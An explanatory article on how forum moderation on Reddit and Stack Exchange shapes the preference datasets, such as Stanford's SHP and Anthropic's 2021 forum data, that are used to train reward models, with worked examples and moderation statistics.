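# How content moderation on forums shapes the preference data used to train AI models

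## How forum comments become preference pairs

A large language model first learns to predict text. That alone does not make it answer questions the way people would like, so developers then train it further on human judgments. These judgments often come in a preference dataset, which is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the one people preferred. Companies usually get the labels by paying people to compare responses. Some datasets instead take their prompts from questions on internet forums, their responses from the comments underneath, and their labels from the votes that forum users have already cast.

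Moderators and bots remove some replies to a question before a dataset's builders collect them, so no preference pair can include those replies. The effect on the data, and on a model trained on it, depends on who can remove a comment, how soon they do it, what trace remains, and what the builders then discard themselves.

### What a reward model learns from a pair

Developers work with pairs because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on that training method, Lambert points out that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He adds that the label is relative, meaning the preferred response is better than the other one, but both may be wrong.

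Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, also called a preference model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single numerical score. They then use those scores to train another model. That model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

The standard way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference of their scores:

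P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a response a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances.

The scores start out as guesses, and training adjusts them until the formula gives high probabilities to the outcomes in the dataset. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, use this penalty for each pair:

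log(1 + e^(score of the worse response − score of the better response))

The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice people made. It is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two responses equally, 0.13 if it scores the preferred one two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred one two points lower. Training reduces the average penalty over all pairs. A response that appears in no pair adds nothing to this average, so the model's score for that kind of text depends on its resemblance to text in the pairs.

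### From the comment box to the vote

Apart from the Stack Exchange data, most of the forum preference data discussed below comes from Reddit, which is divided into topic communities, or subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Filtering can begin before a text is public. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a feature that checks a draft post against the moderators' rules and blocks submission until the draft complies, for instance by ending in a question mark. The researchers tested it in an experiment with 97,616 users across 33 communities. That version covered only posts that open a thread, but by August 2026 Reddit's tools included guidance for comments too, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). If a writer gives up at this stage, the draft never enters the public record.

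AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based bot, checks comments once they are posted. The moderators of each subreddit configure it with patterns to look for, such as a banned word, and it either removes a matching comment or holds it for a human to check. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (Jhaver, Birman and colleagues, 2019) describes heavy reliance on the bot, based on interviews with 16 moderators and the researchers' own work as Reddit moderators for over a year. A keyword rule that catches most rule-breaking comments will also catch some innocent ones.

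Some of the rules apply to the author's account, regardless of the text. A subreddit may hold or remove comments from accounts that are too new or have too little karma, the running total of votes on a user's contributions. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Reddit calling these thresholds "invisible barriers" for newcomers. These rules matter more for a preference dataset than the bot's mistakes about spam, because they can block a good answer from someone who joined yesterday.

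Reddit also runs its own site-wide spam detection. Anything that this system or AutoModerator holds, or that users report, goes to the moderation queue, where human moderators approve it, remove it or mark it as spam. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 moderators, who together moderate more than 400 subreddits, about how they use this queue. Some clear it every day like a checklist. Others handle urgent or severe cases first, or use the queue to spot patterns in the community. Most regularly leave it to read the surrounding conversation or the user's history before they decide. Moderators can also remove a comment directly from the thread without using the queue. Because these habits vary, whether a comment stays up depends partly on which team reviews it.

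A comment can also disappear because of its position in a thread. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) reports, based on information from moderators, that removing a comment sometimes removes all the replies to it. The paper excludes 1,051,623 comments from its collection of removed comments for this reason, since a reply in such a thread may not have broken any rule.

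Each of these actions goes into the subreddit's moderation log, which is private by default, though some moderators invite a bot to publish it. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) counts 5,685 comment removals, 278 comments marked as spam and 3,374 comment approvals in such published logs. The logs leave out comments that nobody acted on, so these figures can't be used to calculate a removal rate. They do show that moderators spend much of their effort approving comments.

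Subreddit rules and the tools that enforce them keep changing. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits and found that rules on AI-generated content were still uncommon, though their number had more than doubled. Reddit's new Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a comment breaks the intent of a rule, and The Next Web reports that this and other new tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work. About 700 communities had tested the Rules Hub by August 2026. The well-known Reddit preference datasets predate these tools and reflect keyword-based moderation.

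Readers vote on the comments that survive moderation. A comment's vote score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one point that Reddit gives every comment at the start. Scores reflect more than quality, because early comments are seen by more people and so collect more votes, and because scores are public and a high one attracts further upvotes. Reddit also alters the displayed score slightly to confuse spam bots. Removing a comment normally ends the voting, because ordinary readers can no longer see it, so any score it keeps reflects a shorter voting period.

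### Removed comments, deleted comments and the time of collection

A comment is "removed" when a moderator, a bot or the platform takes it down, and "deleted" when its own author does. The difference matters here because authors who delete their own comments aren't enforcing a forum's rules. Reddit's data interface distinguishes the two by replacing the text with "removed" or "deleted", although *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) notes that it is unclear how the marking worked in the site's early years. When people close their accounts, their old comments can stay up with the text intact and "[deleted]" in place of the author's name. According to an analysis cited in *The anatomy of Reddit*, such comments make up around 25% of the data. A filter for "deleted" comments could therefore drop different comments depending on whether it reads the text field or the author field.

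Dataset builders cannot read a removed comment on the live site, but an archive may still have its text. The best-known archive is Pushshift. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes it as collecting Reddit data in real time and publishing monthly files. The release covers 5.6 billion comments from June 2005 to April 2019 and records when each was posted and when Pushshift fetched it. If Pushshift fetched a comment before it was removed, the archive holds the original text; otherwise it holds only the placeholder "[removed]". *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) uses this placeholder to identify removed comments across 50,690 subreddits.

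How much removed text an archive keeps thus depends on how soon after posting it copies the comments. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) found in preliminary work that most removals happen within three days of posting. A second check of 452,000 comments after more than two months showed that the original check at seven days had already caught 92.89% of the removals. A copy made within minutes of posting will therefore include most of what human moderators later remove, though perhaps not what a bot removes at once. A copy made a month later will look much like the live site.

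A preference pair needs each comment's text and its settled vote score. A copy made in the first minutes after posting captures the text before the votes have come in, and by the time voting settles, a removed comment's text is gone. Dataset builders who want to include removed comments can therefore recover their text from early copies, but not the votes they would have received.

### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

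Stanford researchers built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), last updated in March 2023, by scraping Reddit. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. Because early comments get more exposure, the researchers infer that readers preferred one comment to another only if it was posted later and still has the higher score. Extra exposure cannot easily explain that lead. They leave out pairs in which the earlier comment has the higher score.

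The full set of conditions is longer:

- The subreddit has at least 100,000 subscribers. Its posts ask questions or give instructions, its users value helpful responses, and the answers have some root in objective fact.
- The post consists of text, dates from before 2023, has a score of at least 10, and is neither edited nor marked as adult content. Its author is not a moderator or a deleted user.
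- Both comments reply directly to the post, and each has a score of at least 2. Neither comes from a moderator, a deleted user or the author of the post.
- The preferred comment is the later of the two and has the higher score.

In their numbered list, the builders state the timing condition the other way round, with the preferred comment written "no later than" the other. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts both their explanation of the method and the data field for the time gap, which gives the number of seconds from the less preferred comment to the more preferred one.

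The collection method also limited the data in two ways. Reddit makes it hard to get more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit, so the builders started from those and used Reddit's search to find 25 similar posts for each, which gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They took at most 50 comments per post, which could yield 1,225 pairs but in practice yielded far fewer. The resulting pairs are unevenly spread across subreddits. Askengineers, askculinary and askbaking supply about 42% of all pairs, while askhistorians, which Stanford singles out as heavily moderated, supplies 3,541, less than 1%.

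Suppose someone asks in askbaking why their bread keeps collapsing. The question is an unedited text post from 2021 with a score of 40. At 9:00 a user replies that the dough rose for too long, and this comment ends up with a score of 12. At 11:30 another user explains how to test dough by pressing it with a finger, and this comment ends up with a score of 30. Neither commenter is a moderator, and both still have accounts. The later comment has the higher score and both clear the minimum of 2, so the dataset includes the pair, with the finger test as the preferred response, a time gap of 9,000 seconds and a score ratio of 2.5. If the scores were reversed, the dataset would exclude the pair, because the earlier comment's extra two and a half hours on the page might explain its whole lead.

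Suppose a reward model training on this pair starts by scoring the 9:00 comment at 0.9 and the finger test at 0.4. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the finger test, which won the vote, a 38% chance of being preferred. The penalty is 0.97, and training raises the finger test's score and lowers the other comment's. The label doesn't depend on the size of the vote lead, so a result of 13 to 12 would have produced the same one.

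Finally, a comment posted at 9:20 recommends a hotter oven and links to its writer's blog, and AutoModerator removes it because of the link. If it had stayed up and reached a score of 20, it would have beaten the 9:00 comment and lost to the finger test, and the post would have given three pairs instead of one. If it had stayed up but received no votes, its score would have remained at 1, below SHP's minimum, and SHP would have excluded it anyway. So removing the comment changes which pairs it can form only if readers would have upvoted it. Readers presumably would not have upvoted most spam, but they might have upvoted the newcomer's good answer or a joke in a subreddit that bans jokes.

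SHP's builders deliberately chose subreddits that were "well-moderated" and had policies against harassment and bigotry. They warn that the dataset therefore lacks the toxic content a model would need to learn to detect toxicity. They consider the labels a measure of how helpful a response is, and recommend other data for teaching a model to avoid harm. They do not report how many comments moderators had removed from the 18 subreddits before the scrape.

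### Anthropic's 2021 data

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used forum votes before SHP existed. Because careful human comparisons are expensive, they added a stage called preference model pretraining, in which a reward model trains on millions of pairs from public websites before it trains on a small, specific dataset. The pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites (5.8 million training pairs), Reddit (1.1 million) and Wikipedia (1.4 million). The Wikipedia pairs used edits instead of votes, matching a vandalized passage with the version an editor had restored and treating the restored version as better.

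The researchers built each Reddit pair from two comment chains under the same post that were identical except for the last comment. They labeled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. Their description contains no timing condition like SHP's, so some of these labels probably reward comments for being posted early. They used only about fifty subreddits that they believed had the highest quality, and they excluded deleted comments and comments by bots.

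That last phrase could cover text that commenters deleted, text that moderators removed, or both. Anthropic also worked from Pushshift's files, not from the live site, so comments that Pushshift copied before a moderator removed them may have stayed in the data with their text intact. SHP could not include such comments. Two datasets built from the same forum can therefore differ in how much they reflect its moderation. Outsiders cannot check this for Anthropic's data because the company never published it.

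The extra stage let large models learn from fewer examples in the final stage, even where the final task had little to do with forums. The forum rankings transferred better when the researchers split each pair into two separate judgments, one response good and the other bad. This raised accuracy by about 5% on average when the final stage had 500 pairs, and by 2% when it had 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model which has learned a forum's exact ranking often has to unlearn it for the next task. If they are right, later training removes some of the influence that a forum's votes and moderation have on a reward model at this early stage, though they did not measure the effect of moderation itself.

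### Stack Exchange and the larger successor to SHP

Stack Exchange calls any removal a "deletion", whoever does it. Under the rules on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing itself, authors can delete most of their own posts, and moderators can delete anything instantly. Experienced users can delete posts by vote, and their power grows with their reputation, the points they earn mainly from other people's votes. Three users with at least 20,000 points can delete an answer with a score of −1 or lower. In the review queue for low-quality posts, six reviewers with less reputation (four on Stack Overflow, the programming site) can delete an answer with a score of 0 or lower. Four ordinary users can also delete a post by flagging it as spam or abuse.

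When a question is deleted, all its answers are deleted too. Users first close the question, which stops new answers, and after 48 hours others may vote to delete it. Software also deletes closed questions that have gone nine days without an edit and have no positive score, no accepted answer and no answer with a positive score, unless they were closed as duplicates. Stack Overflow's *adventures in delclusionism* (2009) told users that a vote to close a question was really a vote for its eventual deletion, with exceptions such as duplicates.

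A Reddit moderator can remove a comment with 500 upvotes as easily as one with none. On Stack Exchange, a positive score protects an answer from most removals by other users, though not from moderators or spam flags, so the removed answers are mostly low-scoring. Under the site's guidelines, wrong answers "should be downvoted, not deleted". Many poor answers therefore stay visible with a low score, and a dataset can use them as the rejected response in a preference pair.

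Askell and colleagues scored each Stack Exchange answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes and rounding to a whole number. They added a point if the asker had accepted the answer. Answers with negative votes all scored −1. An answer with 7 upvotes, for example, scored 3, or 4 if accepted. They then paired answers with different scores. They could not use answers that had already been taken down, because Stack Exchange leaves those out of the public data files they worked from.

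AI-written answers are an exception to the tolerance for bad advice. Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, days after its release, and moderators began removing them. Such a ban is based on an answer's source, so it can remove correct answers along with wrong ones.

Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* extended the group's earlier method to Stack Exchange. It has 4.8 million preferences from 129 subject areas, more than twelve times as many as the original. The group set looser conditions for Stack Exchange than for Reddit and admitted answers with negative scores, in effect relying on the site's moderation for part of its quality control. It reasoned that because Stack Exchange is more strictly moderated, an answer that stays up there with a negative score is probably wrong rather than toxic, and a model can learn something from it.

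### What part forum votes play now

SHP and the Anthropic data belong to an earlier period. Professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and Lambert describes a trade with contracts, weekly deliveries and prices that start around half a million dollars for a small order. Many teams that can't afford this use another AI model's judgments instead. Developers also want comparisons between responses from the model they are training or a closely related one, which forum comments can't provide because people wrote them. Lambert does not count forum votes among the current sources. Their role in 2025 and 2026 is probably small, although the labs publish too little about their data for anyone to be sure. The clearest recent exception is WorldPM, a set of reward models from 2025 trained on forum votes on a large scale.

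Other public datasets also filter, but at different points. Volunteers wrote both the prompts and the responses for OpenAssistant, which *awesome llm human preference datasets* lists as having 161,000 messages in 35 languages and 461,000 quality ratings. Volunteers also reviewed each other's messages, and those they rejected, for example as spam, were not ranked. This resembles forum moderation, except that the project's own reviewers applied a single set of guidelines. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and picks one or declares a tie. No moderator screens the responses before the vote, but the site's operators filter the votes afterwards, for instance by discarding those from conversations in which a model revealed its name.

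In *HelpSteer 2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that two public datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's set of human comparisons, need updating to remain useful for reward models, because the models that reward models judge have improved. A dataset of Reddit votes would be hard to update. In August 2026 Reddit announced further limits on its public data interface, and Hutchinson reports that it is also hiding more of the site from logged-out visitors to keep scrapers out.

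## Four views of what moderation does to preference data

Dataset builders and researchers who study moderators differ on how removing comments affects preference data. Some credit moderators with making the data good. Others object that moderators' values enter it without any record, or that builders throw away useful judgments when they discard removed comments. Moderation may also matter little compared with how people vote and what builders do afterwards. Only part of this has been argued in print, and the rest is inferred from what builders keep, discard and warn about.

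### Moderation as quality control

SHP's builders say they chose well-moderated subreddits, but Stanford's description of the dataset mentions this only under limitations, not among its four criteria for choosing subreddits. In the same passage, they warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. They name r/AskHistorians as an exception because it is heavily moderated and answers there are supposed to cite sources. They do not claim that moderation produces a better reward model, although their choice of subreddits suggests they expected it to help.

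In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on 1,000 example answers and no preference pairs, so they needed good answers more than good comparisons. They credit "active community members and moderators" with keeping Stack Exchange's standards high, and they attribute the quality of articles on the how-to site wikiHow to heavy moderation. This let them collect text from both sites automatically, whereas they picked their Reddit examples by hand. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute Stack Exchange's more reliable preference data to stricter quality control.

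The case for this view is strongest where votes reward something other than helpfulness. Suppose a joke under a history question gets 500 upvotes and a sourced answer gets 60. This label teaches a reward model to prefer the joke, and more votes of the same kind won't correct it. If a moderator removes the joke early, the sourced answer competes only with other serious answers, and the votes come closer to measuring helpfulness. Moderation also removes comparisons between answers and spam from the dataset, but a developer can easily get those elsewhere.

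Other missing comparisons are harder to replace. If a reward model's training data has no comparisons in which a certain kind of bad answer loses, the model isn't directly trained to score that kind of answer low. Stanford accepts this gap for toxic content and points developers to another dataset. It is less obvious where developers would find the confident, unsourced history answers that r/AskHistorians removes, which look much more like something a language model might write than toxic content does.

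### Moderation as an unrecorded choice of values

A company that pays people to compare responses chooses those people and writes their instructions. Askell and colleagues noted in 2021 that the choice of who provides feedback has broad implications. For forum data, the people who provide feedback include both the voters and the moderators who decide which comments voters can see, and the developers who later train on the data chose neither group.

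In *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, a study of private moderation logs, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) object that the moderator labor behind large user-generated datasets is "poorly understood and documented", even though it directly affects what the datasets contain. They worry that researchers will draw false conclusions about how representative the data is, for instance by taking the comments that remain for everything a community wrote. Public traces don't solve the problem, because a removed comment leaves a placeholder but an approval leaves almost nothing. An outsider therefore can't tell a comment that moderators examined and kept from one that nobody checked. Li and colleagues are writing about Reddit data in general, but their point carries over easily to preference data, where a comparison needs two surviving responses.

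Gerard and Volkova (2026) raise the objection about values in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*. They propose training models on what a community accepts, but warn against reading acceptance as endorsement or consent. What stays on a forum reflects its active members, moderators and site design. People who only read, or who have left, contribute nothing. A model trained on such data may therefore learn the values of "whoever holds power" in the community.

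Gerard and Volkova also point out that a question about weight loss needs different answers in a medical forum, a support group and an academic discussion. Each forum's moderators may be enforcing rules that make sense for their own members. A dataset that pools several forums combines the effects of all those rules, and the model's eventual user belongs to none of the communities that wrote them.

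The little documentation that exists can get lost when other researchers reuse a dataset. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses SHP to train models on preferences. Its summary of the dataset explains the votes and timestamps but omits the builders' remark about well-moderated subreddits.

One reply is that every method of collecting preferences depends on somebody's values, and moderators at least know their forum. Gerard and Volkova themselves argue that outside annotators can misrepresent a community's norms. The reply answers the complaint about values better than the complaint about records. A company can publish the instructions it gave its raters, but an outsider can't tell from a subreddit's public rules which rule led to which removal, or how strictly the moderators applied it.

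### Removals as discarded judgments

A low vote score is hard to interpret because the comment may be bad, or it may have been posted late, repeated an earlier answer or appeared where few people scrolled. When a human moderator removes a comment, someone with authority in the community has decided that it doesn't belong there. For a builder who wants to know what a community rejects, a removal looks like better evidence than a score of 1.

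Dataset builders usually discard comments that moderators removed. *VASTU* (2026), for example, tests whether language models can recognize what online communities value. Its builders drop removed and deleted comments, then use vote scores to measure approval. Comments above the 95th percentile of a subreddit's scores count as high, and those below the 70th count as low. A harmless comment that nobody noticed can therefore end up in the low group, while a comment that moderators removed for abuse appears in neither group. The builders don't argue that removals are uninformative, but their procedure doesn't use them.

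Gerard and Volkova argue from the opposing premise that communities already express preferences through what they accept and allow to persist, while members ignore, downvote or remove what doesn't fit. Their method turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the 150 most similar prompts and scores a new response by how closely it resembles the responses people gave to those prompts. They tested the method on pairs of comments from seven SHP subreddits without giving it any vote labels. It picked the comment readers preferred in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the subreddit. Guessing would get 50%, and a reward model trained on the labels got 65% to 80%.

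This is good evidence that the text a community keeps carries some information about its preferences, but it provides little evidence about removals. Both comments in every SHP pair had survived moderation, and the pool of "accepted" responses included the ones that lost the vote, so the experiment could not show what a removed comment would add.

Some researchers use takedowns as labels. In an early case, Askell and colleagues paired vandalized Wikipedia passages with their restored versions. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat both moderators' removals of posts and rejections of academic papers as verdicts by gatekeepers.

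A removal can have little to do with the text, which makes it a poor label. If AutoModerator holds a good answer because its author's account is new, and a builder labels that answer as rejected, the reward model learns to penalize good answers. The same happens with a reply that disappeared because a moderator removed the comment above it. Using removals as labels also gives moderators more influence. They already limit which responses can be compared, and these labels would let them decide some of the comparisons too. Anyone who objects to moderators' unrecorded values has more reason to object to this, unless the builder also records why each comment was removed.

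### Moderation as a minor influence

The view that moderation hardly matters is an inference from the problems these researchers discuss, as none of them argues it outright. Stanford's list of SHP's limitations covers the demographics of Reddit's users, the factual accuracy of answers and the way votes influence one another, and it mentions moderation only as a safeguard. The reasoning would be that moderators affect which comments are eligible, but votes decide every label, so removing bad comments won't help much if the votes are badly distorted.

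One distortion comes from voters' taste. Zhou and colleagues describe Reddit as a place where people entertain each other more than they help, so witty or sarcastic comments often outscore informative ones. Because they distrusted the top answers on r/AskReddit, they took only questions from it and used those for testing.

Herding, the tendency of people to follow earlier votes, also affects SHP, as the Stanford team that built it acknowledges. The dataset's preference labels may therefore differ from what readers would have chosen without seeing the score. The team leaves open whether herding changes readers' preferences temporarily or permanently.

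Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested this on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program repeatedly picked the newest comment on a post that was gaining popularity and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Across 96,486 comments, a single downvote lowered the final score by 37.4% on average, while an upvote didn't clearly raise it.

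An earlier experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, which Stanford cites in its warning about herding, had found nearly the reverse on another site, where an upvote raised comment scores and a downvote did little. Glenski and Weninger attribute the difference to how the sites display comments. The other site listed comments by time, while Reddit sorts them by votes and by default shows only the top 200. In a long Reddit thread, one early downvote can therefore push a comment out of sight. This can keep its score down even if readers aren't copying each other, because they can't upvote a comment they don't see.

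SHP's timing rule corrects for the head start of early comments, but not for the effect of an early downvote. Suppose an earlier comment would have scored 12 and a later one 15. If an early downvote lowers the later comment's final score by 37%, to about 9, the earlier comment has the higher score and SHP excludes the pair. The reader who cast that downvote has affected this comparison in the same way as a moderator who removed the comment. Most comments in Glenski and Weninger's sample never received any votes, so SHP's minimum score would exclude them however good they were.

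Further filtering happens after collection. Stanford suggests limiting the number of pairs from any one post and perhaps training only on pairs with a large gap in score. It also advises developers to skip an example if it is still too long after they shorten the post, which usually means over 512 tokens (somewhat under 400 words). Long, sourced history answers can therefore satisfy strict moderators and win many votes but still be dropped. Later training may further weaken the influence of forum data, if Askell and colleagues are right that models often have to unlearn a forum's rankings.

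One good reply is that moderation affects voting, because removing a popular joke moves other comments up the page and changes which of them readers see and vote on. Another is that the errors behave differently as a dataset grows. Stray downvotes fall on comments at random, so much of their effect should average out over hundreds of thousands of pairs. But a rule against jokes removes them from every thread in the subreddit, and collecting more threads won't bring them back. This second reply doesn't apply to voters' shared taste for wit, which is as systematic as any rule.

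### The questions that divide them

Which view is most accurate depends first on how much moderators remove and why. If nearly all removals are spam and abuse, quality control is a fair description and little of value is lost. The other views become more plausible if many removals come from account-age rules, house style or a moderator's taste.

It also matters whether removal rates differ by viewpoint. Moderators can remove many comments without favoring any opinion. But if they remove one side's comments more often than equally civil comments from the other side, the objection about values becomes much more serious than a complaint about documentation.

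Even if moderation removes many responses, and some kinds more than others, it might not change what a reward model learns. The model will still score the missing kinds of response, and that score may be too high, too low or about right. The view that moderation is a minor influence depends on the score being about right or on later training correcting it. It is also unclear whether anyone can detect an effect in existing datasets, because strictly and loosely moderated forums differ in topic, membership and voting habits as well, so a difference between models trained on them could have several causes.

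The proposal to use removals as labels would work only if a model trained on them learned something about the text that people outside the moderation team would recognize, and not just which accounts were new or which threads a moderator closed.

Finally, outsiders may be unable to check how moderation affected a particular dataset. A developer can't tell whether moderation improved the dataset or slanted it without a count of removals and the reasons for them, and SHP includes neither.

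## How much is removed, by whom and under which norms

Stanford did not count the removals that shaped SHP, so the best evidence comes from researchers who study moderation. They were not studying preference data and did not all count the same things, so their figures need some arithmetic before they can be compared.

### Norms that most large subreddits enforce

For *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert used a collection of removed comments that had been copied while they were still live. From May 2016 to March 2017, a program saved new comments from Reddit's public stream. A day later it requested each comment again by its identifier, and if the text had changed to "[removed]", it looked up the saved copy. The collection excluded comments that users had deleted themselves.

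The program found 4,605,947 removed comments in ten months, but many of them reveal little about what moderators object to. AutoModerator had written 101,502 of them itself, as warnings to users. Another 23% were replies to other removed comments. The researchers discarded both groups and all non-English subreddits. They then kept the 100 subreddits with at least 5,000 removals each, which left 2,831,664 comments. (The paper gives the average per subreddit as 20,070, although these totals work out at 28,317. Elsewhere it mentions "over 2M" comments, so the lower average may come from a smaller version of the collection.)

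To find the norms behind the removals, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert used 100 classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts into categories. Each one learned from a single subreddit's removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. Every classifier then judged the removed comments from all 100 subreddits, in effect predicting whether its own subreddit's moderators would have removed them too. If at least 85 classifiers predicted removal, the researchers counted the comment as breaking a macro norm, meaning a norm enforced in nearly all large subreddits. Software sorted these comments into ten topics by their vocabulary, and three people read ten comments from each topic and named the norm. They ended up with eight kinds of violation:

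- misogynistic slurs
- racist or homophobic hate speech
- personal attacks
- name-calling, or claiming that the other person is too sensitive
- links to pornography
- verbal attacks on Reddit or on particular subreddits
- abuse and criticism of moderators
- political views for or against Donald Trump, depending on the subreddit

A company writing instructions for paid raters would probably include most of this list. It would have no reason to include criticism of moderators. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert say this criticism is mostly members complaining about particular decisions or asking for more openness. The Trump norm varies by subreddit, so a comment that breaks it in one would be welcome in another. The researchers think moderators remove such comments because they derail discussions. Whether removals favor one political side in general is a separate question.

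The classifiers average over the words in a comment, so they respond to vocabulary more than to argument. When 85 of them flag a comment, it contains words that tend to get comments removed in most subreddits, but 85 moderation teams might not all have removed it. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found a similar problem when it tested its own classifiers on 50 chatbot-written comments that contained the word "mod" without criticizing anyone. The classifiers flagged even neutral mentions. Moderators may not be much more discerning. In the study's data, they had removed over 80% of the comments containing "mod" in 34% of subreddits, though that rate depends on how many removed comments the dataset included.

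Posts and comments that mention moderators are a tiny part of what moderators remove. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that the average community in its sample removed 102 posts and comments that did not mention moderators for each one that did. Removing the ones that do would take almost nothing from a dataset built from questions about baking or physics.

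### How many violations stay up

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) asked how often moderators miss violations of these eight norms. They examined comments that had not been removed from 97 of the 100 subreddits, since three no longer existed. They also widened the norm about Trump to cover inflammatory political claims from either side, and the norm about hate speech to cover ethnic and religious bigotry.

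The researchers trained 97 new classifiers and flagged any comment that at least 80 of them would have removed. Paid raters who had passed a test then read a sample of the flagged comments. Three raters judged each comment, and the majority decided. The researchers combined classifiers with raters because classifiers alone make too many mistakes, and reading random comments would have been slow when most break no norm. Only about one in five flagged comments was a violation. The researchers also checked unflagged comments by hand and found violations in about 1%.

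Their estimate for r/videos shows how these numbers combine. In one run, the classifiers flagged 25% of the surviving comments, and raters confirmed about 20% of those. Of the other 75%, about 1% were violations that the classifiers had missed:

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0575, or about 5.8%

Each input comes from a limited sample, so the researchers redrew the samples at random 1,000 times and took the median result. For r/videos, the median was 5.95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.16% to 9.22%. Estimates for single subreddits are therefore rough, but combining all 97 reduces the error.

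Overall, 6.25% of surviving comments broke a macro norm in 2016–2017 (95% interval 5.36% to 7.13%), compared with 4.28% in the last three weeks of December 2020 (2.50% to 6.26%). These figures come from the abstract and results. The introduction gives 6.39% and 4.44%, and Park and colleagues do not explain the difference. Repeating the random draws is unlikely to have caused it, because the median of 1,000 results should move by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The introduction's figures probably come from an earlier version of the analysis. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

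Moderators had removed 4.86% of violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second. The increase is less certain than the finding that both rates were low, because the second period was short and the researchers had only eight rated comments per subreddit for it, compared with 32 for the first. They also suggest that some troublemakers may have moved to newer subreddits.

Enforcement varied with the kind of violation. In 2016–2017 moderators removed 35% of the comments with pornographic links, which a bot can recognize from the address, and 26% of those that abused or criticized moderators. They removed only about 4% of misogynistic or vulgar comments and 4% of inflammatory political claims. Almost half of the violations they left up were personal attacks.

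These surviving comments can end up in preference data. In 2016–2017 they averaged a score of 7.32, compared with 10.27 for comments in general, and in 2020 the averages were 6.07 and 12.17. Many would meet SHP's minimum score of 2. Because readers liked them less on average, they would probably appear more often as the rejected response than as the preferred one, which is what a developer would want. Voters would then be responsible for some of the benefit that the quality-control view credits to moderators.

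### What else moderators remove

Park and colleagues left local norms, which apply in only one subreddit or a few, out of their estimates. One example they give is r/science's norm of removing all comments that aren't about the science itself. Their figures still allow a rough estimate of how many comments are removed for reasons other than breaking a macro norm.

The 97 subreddits had about 252.6 million surviving comments in 2016–2017. If 6.25% of these broke a macro norm, moderators left up 15.8 million violations. That was 95.14% of all violations, so they removed the remaining 4.86%, or about 0.8 million. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert's collection holds roughly 2.6 million removed comments from the same subreddits and months. By this estimate, only about three in ten removed comments broke a macro norm.

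The other seven in ten removed comments must have broken a local rule, come from an account that did not meet a subreddit's conditions, or offended in a way that raters could not see. The raters read each comment without its thread, so they would have missed an insult that only makes sense as a reply. Even so, the estimate suggests that most removals enforce rules narrower than a ban on slurs and abuse. This weakens the assumption that a developer loses only toxic text, which other datasets can supply, because an ordinary answer to a question is much more likely to break a local rule than a ban on abuse.

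In the same figures, moderators and bots removed about 2.6 million of some 255 million comments, or 1%. The true rate was higher, because the count leaves out replies that disappeared along with another comment and anything removed after the first day. The count probably also leaves out many removals by bots, which can remove a comment before a program reading the stream has saved its text.

### The work of bots and humans

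Moderation logs record those fast removals. Li and colleagues studied logs of more than three million actions from 126 subreddits. Of these subreddits, 84 publish their logs through a bot. Many of the 84 cover niche topics or strongly oppose censorship, so the researchers also wrote to the moderators of 400 randomly chosen subreddits, and 42 teams shared their logs. The full sample includes three subreddits with over a million subscribers. It isn't a random sample of Reddit, and moderators who share their logs may be unusual.

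Only 39 of the 967 moderator accounts were bots, but they performed 73% of all actions. Across the 126 subreddits, the daily averages for comments were:

| Action | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a comment or mark it as spam | 4,508 | 1,477 |
| Approve a comment | 43 | 1,017 |

Bots account for three quarters of comment removals and almost none of the approvals. Some moderators set their bots to catch as much as possible, then restore comments the bots should not have removed. In these subreddits, a bot's removal is often provisional, so more removals are recorded than comments that stay down.

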